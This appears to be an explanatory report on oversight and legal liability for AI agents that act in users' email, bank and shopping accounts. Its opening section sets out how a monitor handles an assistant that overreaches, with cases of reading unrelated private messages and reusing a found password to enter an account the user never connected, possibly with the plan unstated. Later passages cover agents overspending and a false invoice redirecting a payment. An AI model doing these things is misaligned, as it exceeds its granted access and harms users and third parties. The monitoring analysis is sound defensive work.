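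The two rules for reading can be combined. The task rule is a good guide to what the monitor should record and when it should tell the agent to narrow its search, since neither response interrupts anyone. The sharing rule is a better guide to when the monitor should interrupt the user. Searches for passwords or login codes and sustained reading of other people's private messages deserve a stronger response, even if no information leaves the account.

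### Four cases

| Case | Sharing rule | Task rule | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading bank records to find a taxi fare | Allowed | Allowed for the days of the trip | Let it run and record the dates |
| Opening unrelated private messages | Allowed until the agent shares or misuses them | Overreach | Record one mistake, hold further reading if it continues |
| Sending an account number to an employer | Needs checking | Allowed only if the claim requires it | Hold the email until the user confirms |
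| Planning to reuse a password found in email | Misuse if the agent tries it | Overreach, unless the user asked for it | Record the plan, block the attempt |

Both rules permit the assistant to read bank records to find a taxi fare, because the user asked for the costs of the trip and the fare is one of them. The rules differ over how much the assistant may read. Three days of card transactions is within what the task requires. If the assistant downloads two years of them because the bank's tool offers no shorter period, the task rule would count most of that as overreach. The fault in that case lies with the tool, and flagging the download to the user would achieve little. It would be better to request a shorter period where the bank supports one.

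**Opening unrelated private messages.** A search for "Tuesday" might return both the train booking and a friend's message about a divorce. Opening the friend's message once is an ordinary search error. If the assistant then reads the rest of the conversation, it can no longer be looking for a receipt. The sharing rule gives the monitor no reason to act at either point. The task rule does, and it is the better rule here because the friend bears part of the harm and cannot object. The monitor could pause further reading in that conversation and tell the assistant to return to the claim. It would need to involve the user only if the assistant gave a plausible reason to continue.

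Under the sharing rule, a monitor should take notice when an agent sends the user's account number to an employer, because financial information is leaving the account. But the number may be a proper part of the claim, since the employer needs to know where to send the money. Contextual integrity separates the possibilities better than either rule does. If the form asks for an account number and the address belongs to the finance department, the recipient, the type of information and the condition for sharing it all fit. If the employer already pays the user's salary into that account, the number may be unnecessary. If the request came from the false hotel invoice, the recipient is wrong.

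The monitor may not be able to tell these situations apart, particularly if it can't see the form, and the email can't be recalled once someone has read it. It would therefore be worth interrupting the user with one question that shows the recipient and the last four digits. Once the user has confirmed an employer and account, later claims involving the same two could go through without another question.

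An assistant looking for a train receipt in email may come across a password and plan to reuse it. Coming across the password breaks neither rule. The monitor should record the plan without copying the password and examine the next few tool calls closely, but it shouldn't block anything just because the assistant mentions reusing the password in its reasoning.

If the assistant drafts a call that would enter the password, the monitor should block it under either rule. The user connected four accounts, and this call would give the assistant access to a fifth, which may hold a saved card and a record of every journey. The assistant's motive doesn't justify the sign-in, since it could ask the user to download the receipt or sign in themselves. The monitor has to check for such calls even when the assistant's reasoning never mentions a password, because the assistant may not have stated its plan.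 If the assistant has already signed in, it should stop and sign out, and the user should be told which account it entered and change the password.

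## Does the user's permission bind banks and other services, and who bears a loss?

Even if the user had told the assistant to sign in to their rail account with their password, the rail company might still object to software using its accounts. If the assistant bought a $300 ticket when it only needed to get a receipt, the user, the rail company, the bank or the assistant's maker would have to bear the cost.

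The law has detailed rules for people who act on behalf of others, but few for software that does so. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a US appeals court opinion about a shopping agent, Smith (2026) found little or no case law on assigning responsibility for what such agents do.

### Actual and apparent authority

When one person (the principal) lets another (the representative) act for them, agency law determines which of the representative's actions bind the principal. Most US states follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A representative has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. They have apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes, from the principal's own words or conduct, that they may do it.

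Suppose a café owner tells a supplier that an employee handles the ordering, then privately tells the employee to spend no more than $500. If the employee orders $900 of coffee, the owner owes the supplier $900, because the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit. The owner can then try to recover the loss from the employee, who disobeyed the instruction.

What a user has agreed to let an AI agent do is close to actual authority, while the agent's scope can create something like apparent authority. A retailer that receives an order from a signed-in account, with a valid token and a saved card, has good reason to think the customer approved it. In Luitel's example, the retailer never saw the instruction to find a shirt without buying it, so the user might have to pay. But the retailer's belief has to be reasonable. A retailer that knows it is dealing with software would have a weaker case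 if it accepted an order for 500 apples from a customer who always buys five.

The comparison is limited because the Restatement describes a relationship between two persons, in which the representative agrees to act and owes the principal loyalty and care. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, reports that people at the group's autumn 2025 symposium disagreed about whether agency principles apply to AI agents at all.

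A user can't get out of a purchase merely because no person approved it. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions.

### What a general power of attorney leaves out

The closest legal equivalent to a standing grant is a power of attorney, a document that lets one person handle the affairs of another, called the principal. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that many US states have adopted, a general grant of authority doesn't cover certain acts unless the document expressly mentions them. These include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who will receive an account when the principal dies, and passing the authority on to someone else. Such acts can give away the principal's property or upset their plans for it, and someone who signs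 a broad form may not have considered that it could allow them.

No such rule applies to consent screens for AI agents, and ChatGPT users can't connect Gmail with read-only access. A rule modelled on the Act would require the user's separate consent for the most dangerous uses, such as resetting a password or giving another agent access. Chrome's list of actions that need the user's confirmation partly does this, but Google chose the list and can change it.

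A human representative also has duties that fill the gaps in the document. The Consumer Bankers Association cites Washington state law, which requires the representative to follow the principal's reasonable expectations to the extent the representative knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. A person who breaks these duties can be sued, but an AI agent has no money and can't be a defendant, so any such duty would have to fall on its maker. The association warns that if these duties don't apply, a shopping agent's maker may feel little need to ask for consent before taking a commission from a shop.

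The Act also binds outsiders. If a bank refuses a properly acknowledged power of attorney without a permitted reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay legal costs. A user has no similar remedy if a bank refuses to deal with an AI agent they authorized through a consent screen.

### When an agent overspends from a bank account

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit what consumers lose to unauthorized transfers from their bank accounts. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains the limits that apply when someone loses a card or code, or a thief takes it:

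- The customer bears at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss.
- They bear at most $500 if they report it later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first unauthorized transfer.
- After those 60 days, there is no limit on their liability for further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

An agent's mistaken transfers may not count as unauthorized. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. This seems at first to protect a user whose agent overspends, since an agent told to spend $60 has no actual authority to spend $400.

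But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* lists debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer as access devices, so a bank password that allows transfers appears to qualify. The official commentary applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and the consumer is fully liable for those transfers until they notify the bank.

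Suppose the user gives the assistant their bank password and tells it to spend no more than $60 on groceries. On Monday, it sends $400 to an online seller, and nothing arrives. The user finds out on Tuesday and phones the bank to say the assistant's transfers are no longer authorized. On Wednesday, it sends another $300. The table shows how much the user would lose if an AI agent counts as a person who was furnished the password, and how much they would lose in a case of theft.

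| Who makes the transfers | User's share of Monday's $400 | User's share of Wednesday's $300 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with the user's debit card | $50 | $0 |
| A thief who stole the password from the assistant's maker | $50 at most | $0 |
| The assistant, with the password the user gave it | $400 | $0 |
| The assistant, if the user complains only to its maker | $400 | $300 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Typing "stop" in the chat, or disconnecting the bank in the assistant's settings, doesn't notify the bank. Notifying the bank changes who bears later losses but may not stop the assistant, so the user should also change the password.

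The second row shows that sharing a password doesn't remove all protection. The user gave the password to the assistant's maker, not to the thief, and the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat payments made with login details stolen in a data breach as unauthorized. Benton adds that a bank can't use the customer's negligence or its own terms to increase the customer's liability. A term that forbids sharing passwords therefore can't make the user pay for the theft.

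### Is the law on this settled?

Tang (2026), in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note from the law firm Goodwin, considers the division of losses between user and bank largely settled. On this view, users who share their login with a person or an AI agent bear the consequences, unless they have told the bank that the permission has ended or the bank has broken its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain. It asks whether authorizing an AI agent counts as providing an access device, and what happens if someone compromises the agent. Its doubts carry some weight because its members would have to cover more losses if the exclusion didn't apply.

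Regulation E refers to transfers by a "person", which leaves room to argue about who made a payment sent by an AI assistant, but the user bears the loss on either reading. If the assistant is only a tool, the user arguably made the payment, so it can't be unauthorized. If the assistant's maker made the payment through its software, the exclusion applies because the user gave the maker the password.

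The user may have a better case when the agent uses a token, because the bank issues the token to the agent's maker and the user never handles it or uses it to pay anyone. The user could argue that they furnished no access device, in which case the agent's lack of actual authority would matter again. The bank would reply that approving the token on a consent screen amounts to handing over a card.

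Prompt injection is harder still. If a false invoice leads the assistant to pay a stranger, the stranger never had the user's password. The user could argue that the stranger fraudulently initiated the payment through the assistant, while the bank could argue that the assistant initiated it with access the user had supplied.

The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized. Signed payment mandates like those in AP2 could help either side show what limit the user had set.

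The Consumer Bankers Association, an industry group, warns that agents' mistakes could be costly for consumers, but it thinks immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests private rules for all parties to agent payments, similar to those of the card networks. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the symposium, but the paper generally doesn't attribute comments, so a reader can't tell where they disagreed with the banks. The paper also misstates one detail of Regulation E. It says the exclusion for furnished devices does not apply if the consumer benefited, but a transfer that benefits the consumer does not count as unauthorized at all.

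One argument for legislation comes from the paper's own history, which credits the 1978 Act with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Companies can withdraw voluntary protections, and the paper warns that agents looking for lower costs may use new payment systems, including cryptocurrency, that lack them. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, another bank group, also said in June that Congress and regulators should consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorized to make, according to *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026).

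### Credit cards and claims against the maker

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits the customer's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority could defeat a claim that the agent overspent, because a shop that receives valid card details usually can't know about the user's $60 limit. Tang thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls the point unclear at best.

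Any benefit to the user weakens the claim further. The association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The court held that he couldn't claim unauthorized use because he had benefited from the arrangement. A user who consumes groceries that an agent shouldn't have ordered may also be unable to claim that the purchase was unauthorized.

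A credit card is a safer way for an agent to pay than a bank login. Under Regulation Z, the customer can dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed, even if the agent had authority to buy. If the assistant had paid the $400 by credit card, the user could have disputed the charge because nothing arrived. In practice, according to Tang, the merchant bears the loss. The right to dispute would do little for the spoiled groceries, because the supermarket delivered what the agent ordered.

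Tang expects some customers who regret a purchase to falsely claim a problem with delivery. Merchants with too many disputes can face penalties or lose their payment processor, so they have a reason to refuse orders from agents or demand clearer proof of consent.

Customers have less protection for wire transfers. If the bank and customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

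A user who can't recover the money from the bank or the shop might seek it from the agent's maker. Tang regards such claims as the real gap in the law, because the result depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In one example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour between planes to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, while the maker could respond that the user never mentioned connection times. Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to authenticate the user's instructions and keep records, but a company that follows these rules can still face a claim from its customer.

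Few people would bring such a claim over a small loss. The Consumer Bankers Association reports doubts that consumers could bring these claims in significant numbers, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses that prevent most online customers from suing as a group. If an agent overspends through a bank login, the user will most likely bear the loss under current US rules.

### Banks that find agents in their customers' accounts

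On 22 October 2026, Mills reported that major US banks were detecting third-party AI agents inside customers' accounts. Most of the agents had the customer's permission and password. In this context, "unauthorized" meant that the bank hadn't approved the agent, while in Regulation E the word concerns the customer's approval. Some banks had also seen agents contact call centres or do things they didn't seem to have been told to do.

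The report relies largely on unnamed sources, who said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking third-party agents, but a spokesperson for the bank said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements can be true, since a bank may block agents that customers have invited, or act before any have caused trouble. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had simply handed over a username and password.

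JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting agents, and banks were rewriting their terms of service. Most banks already gave agents read-only access, as they do budgeting apps such as Quicken, or were moving towards it. Several executives said they would have to compromise because customers will want to use agents.

The customer probably bears the loss if they gave the agent the password, but the bank probably bears most of it if the agent got in some other way. The bank has the burden of proof, yet one executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell these cases apart. Benton also notes that a bank can count as having notice of an unauthorized transfer before the customer reports it, if the bank knows of circumstances that reasonably suggest one. A bank that spots a suspicious agent and lets it continue may therefore be taking on the risk of loss, so it has a strong reason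 to block the agent before checking with the customer.

Read-only access avoids most of these disputes, because an agent that can't start a transfer can't overspend. US law also comes closer to supporting read-only access. A section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directs the CFPB to write rules that let consumers see their financial data and authorize others to see it. The bureau was still revising those rules in January 2026, and the section does not assign liability if an agent misuses the data.

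### Amazon against Perplexity

Courts have examined a refusal of this kind only in a dispute over shopping. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow this. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

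An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In 2016, in a dispute between Facebook and Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even when users had given it their passwords. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before Amazon's case. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order and cancelled it on 4 August.

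The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law. Smith also pointed out that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

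The opinion covers only access under the two computer laws, on the facts before the court, so it does not establish that a user's consent overrides a platform's refusal. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

The ruling may not help agents that work differently from Comet. An assistant that signs in to the user's bank from a data centre looks more like Power Ventures than like Comet, so a bank might still be able to use the hacking law against its maker. The law firm WSGR advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use.

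Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The ruling depended on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's, so evidence of such contact could change the result.

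Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use stored details without seeing them. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions that customers had agreed to. The user may therefore be the one in breach of those conditions, even if the agent's maker has broken no hacking law.

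### The case for a right to delegate

Platforms can currently use these terms to exclude any agent, including one that is safe and does only what the user could do by hand. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue for limiting that power. They propose that account holders should have a qualified right to let software use their accounts for them. The right would meet several conditions:

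- The user can withdraw it at any time.
- The agent acts as the user's representative and doesn't become a new account holder.
- The agent can do only what the user is entitled to do and has authorized.
- It concerns how the user exercises existing rights, so it doesn't entitle anyone to new data, a new interface or a way around security checks.

Their economic argument starts with investment. A user spends time setting up an assistant for a particular service, and the assistant's maker spends money adapting it. The service can then block the assistant or charge for access. If users and makers expect this, they invest less, and useful automation never appears.

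An unconditional right would lead the makers of agents to spend too little on safety, because they don't bear all the harm their agents cause to platforms or other people. Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. A platform could refuse agents that failed to meet standards for authorization, audit records, request rates, security and collecting as little data as possible, but it couldn't reject an agent that met them just for being software. In their simulations, this arrangement wastes less value than full control by either side, but they chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from a real market.

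Zhang and Xu don't think one rule suits every service. A shopping agent mainly helps its user find a better price, though it may also disrupt the shop's advertising and fraud checks. An agent in a messaging account reads messages from other people who haven't agreed to it. By that reasoning, the case for a right to delegate is stronger for the user's own card transactions than for their mailbox.

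Certification could show that an agent keeps records and stops when the user withdraws access, but not that the agent will interpret "claim back the costs" correctly. And if lawmakers created the right without changing Regulation E, banks would have to admit certified agents while users still bore losses from the agents' mistakes.

### Payment consent in the UK and the EU

European law already has something close to certified delegation for bank accounts. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, customers can use a licensed company to read their payment accounts or start payments from them. The company has to identify itself to the bank, but the bank can't insist on a contract and may deny it access only for objectively justified reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 take the same approach. An agent's maker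 could obtain a licence or work through a company that has one, but an agent that signs in with the user's password would not have this protection.

EU and UK rules treat a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A record showing that someone used the right card or password does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss in the EU and £35 in the UK, but a customer who was grossly negligent with their security details can lose the whole amount.

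Neither has an exclusion as explicit as Regulation E's for someone to whom the customer gave a password. That gives a user whose agent overspends more room to seek a refund, but doesn't guarantee one. The bank could argue that the user consented through the agent, or was grossly negligent in giving the agent the password. The UK Treasury's consultation on agentic payments is an opportunity to clarify this.

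A user is better protected if a licensed company started the payment. The bank refunds the user, then recovers the money from the company if the company was responsible. The company has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly. An American user in the same position may have to pursue the agent's maker alone.

European rules also make it harder for an agent to pay while the user is away. For most online payments, the customer must confirm with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the confirmation must be tied to a specific amount and payee. The rules allow an exemption for a series of equal payments to the same payee, but the total of a weekly grocery order usually changes. The bank may also exempt payments to payees the customer has put on a trusted list, which could include a supermarket.

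Variable recurring payments, part of the UK's open banking standards, are a closer match to the grocery rule. The customer approves a maximum for each payment and for each period, and the bank enforces both. At first, the largest UK banks had to support these payments only for transfers between a customer's own accounts, so whether an agent can use them at a supermarket depends on the bank and the shop.
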